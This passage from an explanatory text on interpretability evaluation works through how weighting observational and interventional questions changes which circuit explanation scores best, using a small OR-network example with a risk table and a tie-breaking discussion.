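| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 20.4% | 8% |

With the first set of weights, P's risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.1%, so P looks better. With the second set, P's risk is four times as high and Q looks much better. The first set might suit someone who wants to predict ordinary behaviour, and the second someone investigating particular failures. Even with the first set, the 5.1% figure would mislead a reader who did not know that P gets 40% of counterfactual questions wrong. Reporting the error at each level lets readers apply their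 own weights.

### Why dropping questions cannot settle a tie

In the *realisable* case, where at least one admissible explanation is exact on every question, asking fewer questions cannot single out one of several equally good explanations. An explanation that is exact on a set of questions is also exact on every subset, so removing questions never eliminates an exact explanation and may make others exact too.

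The earlier network, in which A and B both copy the input bit and the output is A OR B, gives a numerical example of the effect. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the admissible explanations are the four possible circuits. Everything outside a circuit is fixed at 0, so intervening there doesn't change the circuit's output. One task uses only ordinary runs. The other gives ordinary runs a weight of 0.6 and each of four interventions (setting A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1) a weight of 0.1.

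| Circuit | Risk on ordinary runs only | Risk with the four interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither copy | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A only | 0 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both copies | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only A is wrong about two of the interventions. Forcing B to 1 makes the network always output 1, but the circuit outputs 0 whenever the input is 0. With A forced to 0, the network still outputs the input through B, but the circuit always outputs 0. The circuit is wrong half the time in each case, so its risk is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dropping the interventions lowers this risk to 0 and creates the tie with the complete circuit.

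*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends asking more questions, especially about well-chosen interventions, when the cause of a tie is redundancy in the network, as it is here. When the cause is that the admissible explanations are so flexible that many fit the same data, it recommends restricting 𝓔, for example by preferring simpler explanations. Such a restriction can produce a single best explanation, but readers should treat the restriction as an assumption, not as a finding about the network.

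Dropping questions can break a tie when no admissible explanation is exact, as is normal for large models. Suppose one proxy gets 1% of observational questions and 12% of interventional ones wrong, while another gets 3% and 10% wrong. With equal weights, both have a risk of 6.5%. If the researcher drops the interventional questions, the first proxy has the lower risk, 1% compared with 3%, even though it is less accurate at predicting what happens when parts of the network change.
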